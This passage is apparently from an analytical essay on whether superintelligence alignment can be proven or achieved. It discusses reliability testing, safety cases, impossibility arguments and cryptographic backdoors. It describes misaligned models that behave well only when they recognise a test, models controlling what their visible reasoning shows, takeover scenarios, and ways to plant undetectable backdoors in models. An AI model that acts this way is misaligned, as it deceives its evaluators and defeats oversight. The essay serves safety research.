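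A good track record doesn't justify such strong beliefs either. If we again start from no opinion, and a method has produced a successful system n times out of n, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For an AI company that has trained ten well-behaved models, this leaves roughly a 1 in 12 chance that the eleventh will fall short, provided it resembles the others. A superintelligence would differ from its predecessors in how intelligent it is, which is the difference that worries people.

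The systems may still be reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention the telephone switches in the US Bell system, which ran on complex software and reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. They argue that engineers might build a system this reliable and not know it until people had used it for a very long time. In the terms of the four cases, this corresponds to a system that is aligned but has not been shown to be.

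Alignment may be easier to show than reliability in one respect. The rule of three treats failure as a rate, so the risk adds up with every hour of operation. But a fault-free program never fails because of a fault, however long it runs. Someone who is justifiably 99.9% sure that a program is fault-free can therefore put the risk that a fault will ever cause a failure at no more than 0.1%. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) examines how good such judgments are. If alignment is a stable property, evidence for it could work in the same way, and nobody would need 340,000 years of testing. However, the evidence would have to come from something other than counting hours without failure, and a risk of 0.1% is still a million times one in a billion.

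### How regulators responded

Regulators still had to approve or reject software-based systems, and in aviation they stopped requiring a numerical failure rate for software. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the airliner target of one failure in a billion hours excluded software faults. They quote the avionics software standard DO-178A, whose drafters had looked for ways to estimate the probability of software errors and found none that deserved enough confidence. The drafters therefore set no numerical limit on software errors and gave guidelines for good practice and documentation instead. A later standard, quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, states the same conclusion about prediction methods in almost the same words. Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators still required a very low probability of failure but accepted a kind of evidence that could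 not establish it.

In 1991, draft guidance from Britain's nuclear regulator barred a plant's safety analysis from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A demand is an occasion on which the software has to act, such as an emergency shutdown. By the rule of three, about 30,000 trials without a failure would support that figure, which is a feasible amount of testing. A plant that has to be safer than that needs separate safeguards to make up the difference.

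Both approaches are hard to transfer to superintelligence. A standard for good practice is useful only if people know which practices work, and nobody has built an aligned superintelligence to learn from. A cap works only if some other safeguard can cope when the system fails. In a reactor, a second shutdown mechanism can do this because the faulty software isn't trying to defeat it. The equivalent for a misaligned superintelligence is control, and people are about as unsure whether they could control such a system as whether they could align it. If a regulator accepted no claim of extinction risk below one in 10,000, and no other safeguard reduced that risk, the remaining risk would amount to 800,000 expected deaths in a population of eight billion.

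### Safety cases

Some regulators now let developers choose their own methods and ask them for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Its writers start with a claim such as "this agent is safe to use in our factory", divide it into narrower claims and attach evidence to each. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or a step might not follow. AI companies have started to write safety cases, and Google DeepMind has published one arguing that Gemini 2.5 lacks the abilities required for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

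*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a 12-week role-play that tested whether a safety case would tell a decision-maker enough. A team of four played the safety experts and managers of an invented robotics company that wanted a Gemini coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. They started from DeepMind's safety case and found serious objections to it ("defeaters") that they could not answer.

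So they restricted the agent to the product development team, added controls, and no longer asked management to approve deployment, only to pay for more controls and evidence. They still had little evidence that the new controls would work. Barrett and colleagues conclude that a good safety case is necessary but not sufficient to show that people understand a system well enough to decide about it. They think the gap between having a good case and understanding the system may widen as companies hurry and as AI writes cases that look coherent but that nobody really understands. Their trial was small, and they designed tests of a manager's understanding but didn't give them to anyone.

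They then applied the same method to the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book that building superintelligence would kill everyone, and so distinguished four situations.

| The system | What the evidence is about | What an evaluator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Exists, and engineers can test it directly | The system itself | The answer, within a stated tolerance |
| Exists, but is too complex to test fully | The system under test conditions, and similar systems | Part of the answer |
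| Does not exist yet, but is of a known kind | Predecessors, components and mature theory | Whether the argument is reasonable, given precedent |
| Is unprecedented in kind | Analogies, historical comparisons and contested theory | The quality of the reasoning, and of the process by which experts came to agree |

Today's AI models seem to belong in the second row. Licensing authorities routinely make decisions about systems in the third, such as designs that nobody has built yet. Barrett and colleagues put superintelligence in the last row, where experience can confirm neither the answer nor the argument for it. This is a problem both for anyone who wants to show that a superintelligence would be safe and for supporters of a ban, because the case that it would be catastrophic rests on the same kinds of evidence. Barrett and colleagues suspect that nobody could rebut every serious objection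 to that case either.

They recommend moving out of the last row through iterative development or gradual deployment, so that people learn about each system before going further. Most technologies became safe this way. It works if each step is small enough for evidence from earlier steps to still apply, and if people notice the failures and survive them. Much of the disagreement about superintelligence is over whether it can be reached through steps that meet these conditions.

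### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose that a safety case does arrive at a very small number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take the number at face value. A risk calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe assuming that the calculation is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability that matters is

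P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

If a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, the total risk also depends on the chance that its argument is flawed. Suppose that chance is one in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is also one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the just under one in a billion from the case where the argument is sound. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported risk, and it would stay above one in a million however low the reported figure was. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on global catastrophic risks. Almost all of the zeros in such a figure are irrelevant unless the chance of a mistake is similarly tiny.

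A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw may well be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals in the field received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, writes that the intensive, expensive safety analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents are "so often wrong".

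One of those flawed analyses was a safety study for a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Written before the collider was switched on, it put the chance of creating a planet-destroying form of matter below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%. The study did contain an error. It took as evidence of safety the survival of planets and stars that cosmic rays have bombarded for billions of years, but observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous their universe is. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years. Their corrected argument put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

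One objection is that a flaw could equally mean that the report overstated the risk. Ord and colleagues answer that when a figure is already close to zero, almost any other value would be higher. Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can be completely certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the risks cancel out. They admit that their argument may be wrong, but even someone who thinks it 90% likely to be wrong should raise the reported risk from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

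Several independent arguments can lower the floor. If a second argument also has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the floor in the example drops to one in a billion. A later study took a similar approach to black holes that CERN's Large Hadron Collider might create. It argued that any such black holes would quickly decay. If they didn't decay, they would be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have shown them to be harmless. If both arguments failed, the long lives of certain dense stars would still rule out black holes that could swallow the Earth quickly. As with the programs that vote, though, the benefit depends on the arguments not sharing the same mistake.

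### The calculation about the atmosphere

The most famous safety argument of this kind comes from the Manhattan Project. Some physicists feared that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the heat from this fusion would spread the reaction until the whole atmosphere had burned. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run that risk.

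Three physicists, including Edward Teller, set out the calculation in a 1946 report, a year after the first test. They compared the energy that fusion would release at each temperature with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. Where they lacked data, they assumed the worst, for example that nitrogen nuclei react practically every time they collide. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, although the margin shrank as the air got hotter. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but added that further work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis.

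The Los Alamos physicists were right that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1979, physicists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as seawater contains. But another calculation at Los Alamos was badly wrong. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected a yield of four to eight megatons and got 15, because their model left out reactions in lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Ord and colleagues use this case to show that a model can fail even when experts in a hard science know that the stakes are high.

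The argument that the atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere was far short of a proof, but it was strong. It concerned a specific mechanism and used well-understood physics, with pessimistic values for the unknowns. The atmosphere also could not react to the calculation. Nobody has a comparable theory of what goals an AI will have after training, so an equally pessimistic calculation for a superintelligence would not show that it was safe.

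Some people would go ahead with weaker evidence. A commenter on the forum post *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite* doubts that a lack of mathematical certainty would stop a developer who is 99.9% sure that a system is aligned. Such a developer accepts a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong. If misalignment led to extinction half the time, the risk of extinction would be one in 2,000, or four million expected deaths among eight billion people. In their collider example, Ord and colleagues suppose that society accepts at most 1,000 expected deaths. With the population then at 6.5 billion, and a 10% chance of extinction if the safety argument is flawed, the chance of a flaw could be no more than about one in 650,000.

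A flaw in the argument wouldn't make the system misaligned, and people disagree widely about how dangerous a flaw would be. Someone who expects present methods to produce misaligned systems almost every time will put P(X | not A) near one, while those who expect most trained systems to turn out well anyway will put it far lower and could reasonably accept a weaker safety case.

### When the system recognizes a test

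The rule of three works only if the trials are a fair sample of real use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that such a sample is not always easy to get even for ordinary software, since the same program can be reliable in one setting and unreliable in another. An AI model may also recognize that it is being tested, a problem Apollo Research ran into with Claude 4.6.

Passing tests can be much weaker evidence of safety if a model recognizes when it is being tested. If a misaligned model misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test, it might get through 30,000 tests without a failure, which would normally support an upper bound of one in 10,000 on its failure rate. But if it recognized 99% of them, only 300 tests show how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking, and they support a bound of only one in 100. If it recognized them all, the developers have learned nothing about that behavior.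 They usually don't know how many tests the model recognized. The situation people fear most is also the hardest to imitate, because no test can offer a model a real chance to seize power.

Developers now acknowledge this problem in their own documents. A September 2026 update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It tells readers to consider the results alongside the findings on the model's awareness of evaluations and the limits of monitoring. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, reports more signs of such awareness, according to excerpts published by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

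A well-aligned model could also notice that it is being tested, so evaluators need evidence besides behavior to tell it from a misaligned one. One of the most useful sources so far has been the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, which sometimes shows what a model was trying to do and whether it thought it was being tested.

Visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable source of evidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute interviewed 25 experts for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* and reported in December 2026 that oversight is getting harder. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute does not think that other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

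Evaluators can try to make tests more realistic or rely on records of real use, where there is no test for the system to recognize. But a superintelligence would already have to be running to build up such a record.

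## What it means that alignment cannot be achieved

Better tests and safety cases are useful only if an aligned superintelligence is possible. Some supporters of a ban think it isn't, while others who say that alignment "can't be achieved" mean something much weaker. The claim comes in four strengths:

- *Impossible*: no superintelligence could be aligned, whatever its design.
- *Unfindable*: aligned designs exist among all possible programs, but no method open to people would lead to one.
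- *Unstable*: people could build an aligned superintelligence, but it or its successors would not stay aligned.
- *Beyond present methods*: nobody can build one with today's techniques or anything like them.

If alignment is impossible, or if we could never find a way to achieve it, waiting won't help, so a ban on those grounds should be permanent. If alignment can be achieved but won't last, that supports a permanent ban only if the system would become harmful fairly soon. It would be odd to forbid a system because it might become harmful in a million years, and a system that stays aligned for ten years might be safe to run for five if people could reliably switch it off. If only present methods fail to achieve alignment, the ban should last until someone has better ones.

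### The perpetual safety machine

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, the journal version of his earlier paper, repeats his claim that AI can never be 100% safe, and argues that nothing less is enough when extinction is possible. He gave a compact version of the argument in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break it into premises, which run roughly as follows:

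1. A perpetual motion machine is physically impossible.
2. Controlling a superintelligence forever would take a "perpetual safety machine".
3. That amounts to writing the most complex software ever without a single bug and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more, which nobody has ever done.
4. The system will meanwhile keep learning, modify itself and deal with malicious people.
5. Nobody gets a second chance after extinction.
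6. Formal verification never gives complete certainty, and a system that modifies itself can store parts of its code elsewhere, beyond the reach of any guarantee.

He concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety.

The comparison with perpetual motion makes the conclusion vivid but doesn't support it. Physicists reject perpetual motion machines because the laws of thermodynamics rule out every possible design, not because inventors failed to build one. Nobody has found a comparable law that prevents a very intelligent system from having good goals.

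The premise about bugs is too strict. Most bugs in large programs are harmless or easy to repair, and an aligned superintelligence would presumably try to repair its own. The dangerous bugs are those that change the system's goals or stop it from detecting errors. Keeping those out for a century may be very hard, but it is much easier than keeping out every bug.

The points about verification, even if correct, support only the claim that alignment is unprovable.

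Koçak and colleagues compare this argument with that of Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks people can manage the catastrophic risks through gradual development and countermeasures. The two men agree about what AI can do now. Their dispute is mostly about forecasts of how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure.

The 2022 paper adds a dilemma about control. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. Under what Yampolskiy calls explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it drives to a rest stop because the passenger probably needs a restroom. Under delegated control, it ignores the request and drives to a gym because it thinks the passenger could use a workout. People who keep control may give harmful or contradictory orders,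 but people who hand it to the AI lose it. Yampolskiy infers that no arrangement gives people both control and safety. But he also says that losing control need not be an existential risk, so the dilemma doesn't rule out a system that is aligned and in charge. Many people would still object to such a system because they believe people should govern themselves.

Much of his remaining evidence consists of other people's opinions. He quotes researchers who think control is possible and finds that none gives a convincing argument. He then quotes those who think it impossible and notes that they lack proof and rigor too. One of these quotations does contain a "theorem" that the "global control problem" has no solution. Its proof starts with an AI already proved safe. An attacker extracts the program, removes its safety features and distributes the unsafe copy. That would be a serious problem for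 any government, but the proof assumes that a safe AI is possible.

### Whose values?

Another argument for impossibility is that human values conflict, so an AI has nothing coherent to align with. Suppose three people rank three policies. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces a cycle instead of a ranking.

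Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem is not peculiar to majority voting. With three or more options, no rule that turns any set of individual rankings into a group ranking can meet three conditions at once:

- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

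Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* cites results of this kind from Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018) as evidence against controllability. But Eckersley thinks the constraints in Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI. For example, an AI could consider how strongly people care about each option, which a ranking leaves out.

Eckersley relies mainly on population ethics, which asks how to compare futures with different numbers of people. Its best-known puzzle is the mere addition paradox. It starts with a world, A, of a million people who all have excellent lives, at a welfare level of 100. Adding a million people whose lives are worth living, at level 40, without affecting anyone else, doesn't seem to make the world worse. Bringing all two million to level 75 then seems to make it better, because this raises both total and average welfare and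 removes the inequality. Repeating these steps often enough leads to a world, Z, with an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Each step looked acceptable, so Z should be at least as good as A, yet most people find it much worse. No consistent ranking of worlds can agree with all of these judgments.

Philosophers have proved several theorems of this sort, each showing that a handful of attractive principles can't all hold. Eckersley concludes that an AI should be designed to be uncertain about its objectives instead of maximizing a single fixed one. He doesn't conclude that alignment is hopeless. The theorems also apply to every person and parliament. If breaking one of these principles is enough to make an agent misaligned, everyone is already misaligned, and banning superintelligence wouldn't change that.

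People's disagreement about values is harder to dismiss than the theorems. Vinding (2018), in *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, points out that people disagree almost totally about some basic values, such as how many sentient beings the future should contain. No AI could satisfy both anti-natalists such as the philosopher David Benatar, who think it would be best if no more people came into existence, and some utilitarians, who want as many happy beings as possible.

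One reply is that an AI could be aligned with a fair procedure for settling such conflicts. Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describes alignment as establishing fair principles for incorporating people's different values. Constitutions do roughly this for citizens who disagree. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns, however, that an AI trained to win the approval of a group of raters is aligned with that process, which may not be just, and that a single moderate answer can conceal several incompatible views.

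People also disagree about which procedures are fair, and Arrow's theorem applies to some of those procedures. Reddy's *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values* describes a 2023 paper by Mishra that uses this theorem and a related one by Amartya Sen to argue that training on human feedback can't achieve universal alignment. If "universal" means respecting everyone's values at once, Mishra is probably right. But alignment that falls short of this standard may still be acceptable, just as people who voted against their government don't usually conclude that no acceptable government is possible.

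The other reply is to set a lower standard for alignment. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that he would accept a powerful AI that carries out one crucial task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not require it to share exact human values or resolve moral dilemmas, and says that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". This is far less than most people mean by alignment, but meeting it does not require agreement about population ethics. The value-conflict argument therefore works against an ambitious definition of alignment but has little force against the minimum needed to avoid extinction.

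Even people who agreed about everything might be unable to say what they want from a mind far beyond theirs. *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (Conitzer) explores this problem through imaginary memoirs of humans who serve ants. In one, the humans build bridges and spear anteaters, but they have never studied disease and can only watch when the colonies start dying. In another, they enjoy killing anteaters so much that they breed them on farms and release them next to the colonies. Later humans understand the fungus that is killing the ants but are not allowed to use an antifungal, because the ants couldn't understand it. In the last memoir, a council debates what ants would want if they could grasp relativity, and builds them spaceships.

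Conitzer assumes throughout that each type of alignment is technically feasible, and finds none of them completely satisfactory. In the stories, where humans stand in for a superintelligence and ants for people, the anteater farms leave the ants worse off than if there had been no humans, but the humans who aren't allowed to use an antifungal only help less than they could. Disappointing outcomes alone don't justify a ban, since a superintelligence that only did a few useful things people understood would still be better than a catastrophe. Conitzer also allows that many alignment researchers may have in mind an AI much closer to human level than humans are to ants.

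### Machines with needs of their own

The systems theorist Forrest Landry argues that even a superintelligence that started out aligned would eventually kill everyone. Remmelt Ellen has written up the argument for AI safety forums. The argument concerns machinery that has become self-sufficient, meaning it maintains, produces and replaces all its own parts without human help.

1. The parts keep changing as the system learns new code and makes new hardware.
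2. Some variants happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help them last and multiply. These become more common, whatever the system's goals are.
3. Hardware thrives in conditions that would kill people. Making silicon chips takes temperatures above 1,400°C, and the finished chips run best when very cold.
4. The system cannot detect, predict and correct all the effects its parts have on the environment.
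5. Over time, therefore, the machinery changes the planet to suit itself, and people die.

As in natural selection, nobody has to plan this. Good goals wouldn't prevent it either, unless they led the system to correct the drift.

The difference in needs between machines and humans doesn't lead to extinction by itself. Chip factories already contain furnaces hot enough to melt silicon, and people live near them. Machines could also use the rest of the solar system. Ellen replies that not all the parts would leave Earth, just as not every member of an invasive species would move to another island, and that those that stayed would be enough to cause extinction.

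The argument therefore depends on whether the system can correct its own drift. No system can track all its effects, but keeping people alive requires correcting only the lethal ones. A human body holds its temperature steady without tracking every molecule, and a change in the atmosphere large enough to kill everyone would be easy to measure. Selection also needs variation that gets copied, and a computer can check a copy of a program against the original bit by bit. Landry and Ellen may be right that some harmful effects would be too subtle to notice in time, but to show that alignment is unstable, they need to show that some such effect would escape every possible form of correction.

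In the discussion of Ellen's *The Control Problem*, a critic argues that a well-aligned first AI would have enough leeway to make its successor extremely robust. Ellen replies that one can also insist that a number can be divided by zero, and that the burden of proof is on whoever says such machinery could be safe. Placing the burden there may be sensible when deciding what to build, but it doesn't show that alignment must fail. Landry and Ellen have to prove that claim themselves.

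A long future makes misalignment certain only if the yearly risk doesn't fall fast enough, so Landry and Ellen would have to prove that it doesn't. If a system has a constant 1% chance of becoming misaligned each year, its chance of staying aligned for a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and over a long enough period failure is almost certain. But if the system gets better at correcting itself, so that the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the total risk over all time is no more than 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + …, or 2%. Landry and Ellen expect selection to keep the risk up, and their critics expect a superintelligence to drive it down, but neither side has measurements to support its prediction.

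### Arguments that it is possible

Optimists can also be careless when they claim that alignment is solvable in principle. Ellen complains in *What do you mean with alignment is solvable in principle* that researchers often assert this in a single sentence, supported at best by a loose analogy. A few people have tried to argue for it more carefully.

*A Nonconstructive Existence Proof of Aligned Superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an aligned superintelligence must exist among the possible programs, without saying how to build one. It considers any good outcome that a group of human advisers could bring about. The advisers could receive only finitely many inputs and give only finitely many responses, so a table could list the right response to every input. A computer could in principle follow that table and bring about the same outcome.

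A commenter objects that nothing shows the lookup table to be a superintelligence, and is asked in reply what more anyone could want than the best possible outcome. But the table is only as good as the best human advisers. It also couldn't fit in the universe, because it would need 2³⁰⁰ entries to cover every 300-bit input, and 300 bits is less than 40 characters of ordinary text. The argument shows that a program that behaves well involves no contradiction, at least if people could behave well in its place, but it doesn't show that any physical machine could run one.

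*Turing Test Passing AI Implies Aligned AI* starts from an assumption closer to a real machine, that every person could have an AI copy whose outputs no detector could distinguish from the original's, even with an enormous but limited amount of computation. If a copy replaced the president of the United States and the world turned out detectably different, the rest of the world would have served as a detector, and the copy would have failed the test. The same reasoning applies to each further replacement, until copies hold every position of power. The result is an AI system that governs as people would have governed, which the post counts as aligned. The post also extends the argument to the best possible team of up to ten billion people, which might govern far better than anyone does now.

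The argument is weakest where it goes from one replacement to billions. Each copy might change the probability of some outcome by one in a billion, which nobody could detect. After eight billion replacements, those differences could add up to any change, so the argument works only if the copies are far more exact than a test could confirm. A government of human copies would also have human faults, and under the post's simpler definition it would count as aligned even if it started the same wars as a human government. Nobody knows how to make such copies, and the post itself warns against the more likely alternative, a strongly superhuman AI whose workings nobody can understand.

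A simpler argument uses people as examples. In the passage about flying machines that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky adds that the possible minds include human beings, "some of whom are nice and wish they were nicer". Parents look after infants who have no power over them. Most Hindus in India don't eat beef, although cows couldn't stop them. So one mind can have both general intelligence and concern for the weak, and if the brain works by physical processes, a machine could presumably have both too.

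This is the most persuasive of the three because such minds exist. But people acquired their concern for others through evolution and upbringing, which AI systems don't share. That concern is also patchy, as factory farming shows. No human has been a superintelligence, and a person who became vastly more intelligent and could rewrite their own motives might stop caring about everyone else. The example makes it hard to believe that alignment is impossible for every mind, but it is weak evidence that a company could train a kind superintelligence or that it would stay kind.

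A superintelligence could also be harmless simply by choosing to do nothing. In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky mocks this kind of solution by pointing out that a sponge is also very safe. He thinks an aligned AI must be able to do something powerful enough to stop other people from building a dangerous one. The more an aligned system has to accomplish, the weaker these arguments are as evidence that one is possible.

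### What Yudkowsky and Soares think

Yudkowsky rejects the view that alignment is impossible, though people often count him among those who hold it. In the same MIRI essay he writes that "none of this is about anything being impossible in principle". He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that turn out to work. He compares those ideas to researchers' discovery that neural networks work much better with the very simple function max(x, 0) than with the sigmoid, a complicated function that most networks had used for decades.

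He also denies that alignment is unfindable. With a hundred years and unlimited retries, he thinks that ordinary human science would solve it. His argument that people will fail under present conditions has three main steps:

1. Developers can't train an AI by letting it try to kill everyone and then correcting it, so they have to train it in safe situations and hope that its good behavior carries over to dangerous ones.
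2. Some problems, such as what an AI does with a real opportunity to take over, will appear only in systems that are already dangerous.
3. If the first dangerous system is misaligned, everyone dies, and nobody can learn from the mistake.

Yudkowsky's book with Soares is likewise about present methods. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a critical response, summarizes the book's argument about training with the example of an AI that might one day prefer to replace people with puppets. No reward during training could have discouraged this preference, because replacing people was never an option there. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to end up with a goal that is bad for people, because most of the goals it might end up with would be.

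According to the response, this argument has some merit but doesn't justify so much confidence. The response proposes that developers first build a trustworthy AI that can replace human researchers, then leave the remaining alignment problems to it. This would help only if developers could align the first AI well enough and trust its work on systems more capable than itself. Also, even if most possible goals are bad, that is little evidence about which goals training will produce. Almost no random strings of characters are working programs, but programmers can write working programs because they don't choose characters at random.

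Since Yudkowsky and Soares blame present methods, their argument supports a ban that could eventually end, though it might have to last a long time. Yudkowsky's optimism about the next hundred years depends on unlimited retries as well as time, and a ban provides only time. He writes that getting alignment right on the first dangerous attempt would be a terrible challenge even without a deadline.

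### What evidence could settle it

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | A proof that no sufficiently intelligent mind can keep caring about people | A mind that keeps its concern for people while becoming far more intelligent |
| Unfindable | Approach after approach failing for the same well-understood reason | Methods that keep working on systems much stronger than those they were designed for |
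| Unstable | Self-modifying systems that drift however much correction they get | A rate of drift that falls quickly as correction improves |
| Beyond present methods | Faults that return in stronger models after developers fix them in weaker ones | Fixes that hold as models get stronger, together with a way to read a model's goals |

A proof of impossibility would have to specify exactly what it rules out. According to a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky once suggested that such a proof would have to show, for example, that no AI can modify itself many times with "knowable stability" in its goals and a low total risk of failure, or that nobody can knowably tie those goals to what its programmers intended. Even such a proof could leave room for an AI whose goals are stable without anyone knowing it.

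Failed attempts to solve alignment are weak evidence that no solution can be found. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argues that clean algorithmic problems usually turn out to be either solvable within ten years or provably impossible, so early failures without a proof of impossibility are little reason to think a problem is impossible. The researcher Tobias Baumann adds that designers can freely choose an AI's structure and goals and need only one approach that works. After allowing for the views of others, he estimated at the time of writing that the chance of success was about 80%, though only for alignment with an AI's operators in a narrow sense.

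The claim about present methods is the easiest to study, but in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, the AI company Mechanize accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of making a case that no evidence could refute. Nobody can directly test a prediction about the first superintelligence before it exists, and good behavior in weaker models might not last. But if faults that return in stronger models make the prediction more likely, fixes that keep working in stronger models must make it less likely. How much less depends on how similar the tested models are to a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky thinks they differ in the ways that matter.

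## Whether either claim implies the other

If nobody can prove that a superintelligence is aligned, it doesn't follow that no superintelligence is aligned. People who make this inference often rely on Rice's theorem, which rules out a general test for any property of a program's behavior that some programs have and others don't. But the theorem applies to alignment only if at least one program is aligned.

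### What Rice's theorem takes for granted

If no program were aligned, a general test for alignment would be easy to write, because it could answer "misaligned" every time and always be right. Anyone who uses Rice's theorem to show that no such test exists must therefore assume that some program is aligned. Gumbau Mezquita includes this assumption in his definitions, which call an alignment property non-trivial only if at least one possible behavior is safe. He also writes that his theorem about self-modification does not imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

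This concession is limited because the aligned program doesn't have to be intelligent. To show that their version of alignment is non-trivial, Melo and colleagues give the example of an aligned program that always produces a dummy output the judge accepts. A program that answers every request with "I can't help with that" might qualify. The existence of such a program doesn't show that a superintelligence can be aligned, so Rice's theorem is compatible with the claim that every superintelligence is misaligned.

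We could try applying the theorem to the narrower property of being an aligned superintelligence, assuming that this too depends only on what a program does. A calculator program doesn't have this property, so if at least one program does, the property is non-trivial and no general test for it exists. If no program has it, a test that always answers "no" is correct. So to prove that there is no general test for aligned superintelligence, someone would first have to prove that an aligned superintelligence is possible.

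A newer theorem shows more directly that a system can be safe even if no one has certified it. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper who uses a rulebook to decide whether programs written by an AI may run. The gatekeeper accepts only evidence that a computer can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle proves that any sound rulebook of n bits, meaning one that never admits a forbidden program, leaves out some permitted program only about n bits long. The gatekeeper can add a rule that admits this program, but the longer rulebook will leave out another permitted program.

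### Backdoors that no test can find

Cryptographers have found similar cases in machine learning. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly adds a backdoor that lets anyone with the secret key get a loan approved by slightly changing the application, for example in the last digits of the amount. The model still does well when the bank tests it on ordinary applications.

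"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives two ways to hide a backdoor in a model. The first works on any model and uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model behaves like the original unless the input contains a valid signature. Without the key, someone who can only run the two models has no feasible way to find even one input on which they differ.

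The second hides the backdoor even from inspectors who have the training data and a complete description of the model. It works for a training method called random Fourier features, which starts by drawing random numbers. The dishonest company uses numbers that only look random but otherwise follows the method exactly. An inspector could tell them from truly random numbers only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. A similar trick works for a simple neural network with one hidden layer.

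An honest company using the same method would deliver a clean model, but the bank couldn't tell it from the backdoored one. So a clean model is easy to make here, even though verifying by inspection that it is clean is infeasible.

The bank has other ways to find out besides inspection. It could supply the random numbers itself, or the company could prove that it had carried out the training correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss both options but warn that they help only if computing power is all the company provides. If the bank also relies on the company's expertise, the problem is much harder. Even so, a record of how a system was made can sometimes establish facts about it that no examination of the finished system could.

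It's also possible to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, as on a clock with n hours, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. Nobody knows which ones. To find x + y with this program, a user does the following:

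1. Choose a random number u.
2. Use the program to calculate x + u and y − u.
3. Use the program to add the two results, so that u cancels out.
4. Repeat with new random numbers and take the most common answer.

Each round runs the program three times, so the chance of an error in a round is at most about 45%. If the user repeats the process often enough, the right answer will therefore be the most common one. An attacker who had corrupted the answer for one particular x and y would gain nothing, because the user almost never runs the program on that exact pair.

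Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend this idea to machine learning models under three conditions:

- The correct answers must nearly follow a known kind of mathematical rule, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree.
- The model must be accurate on average, which the user can check with a random sample.
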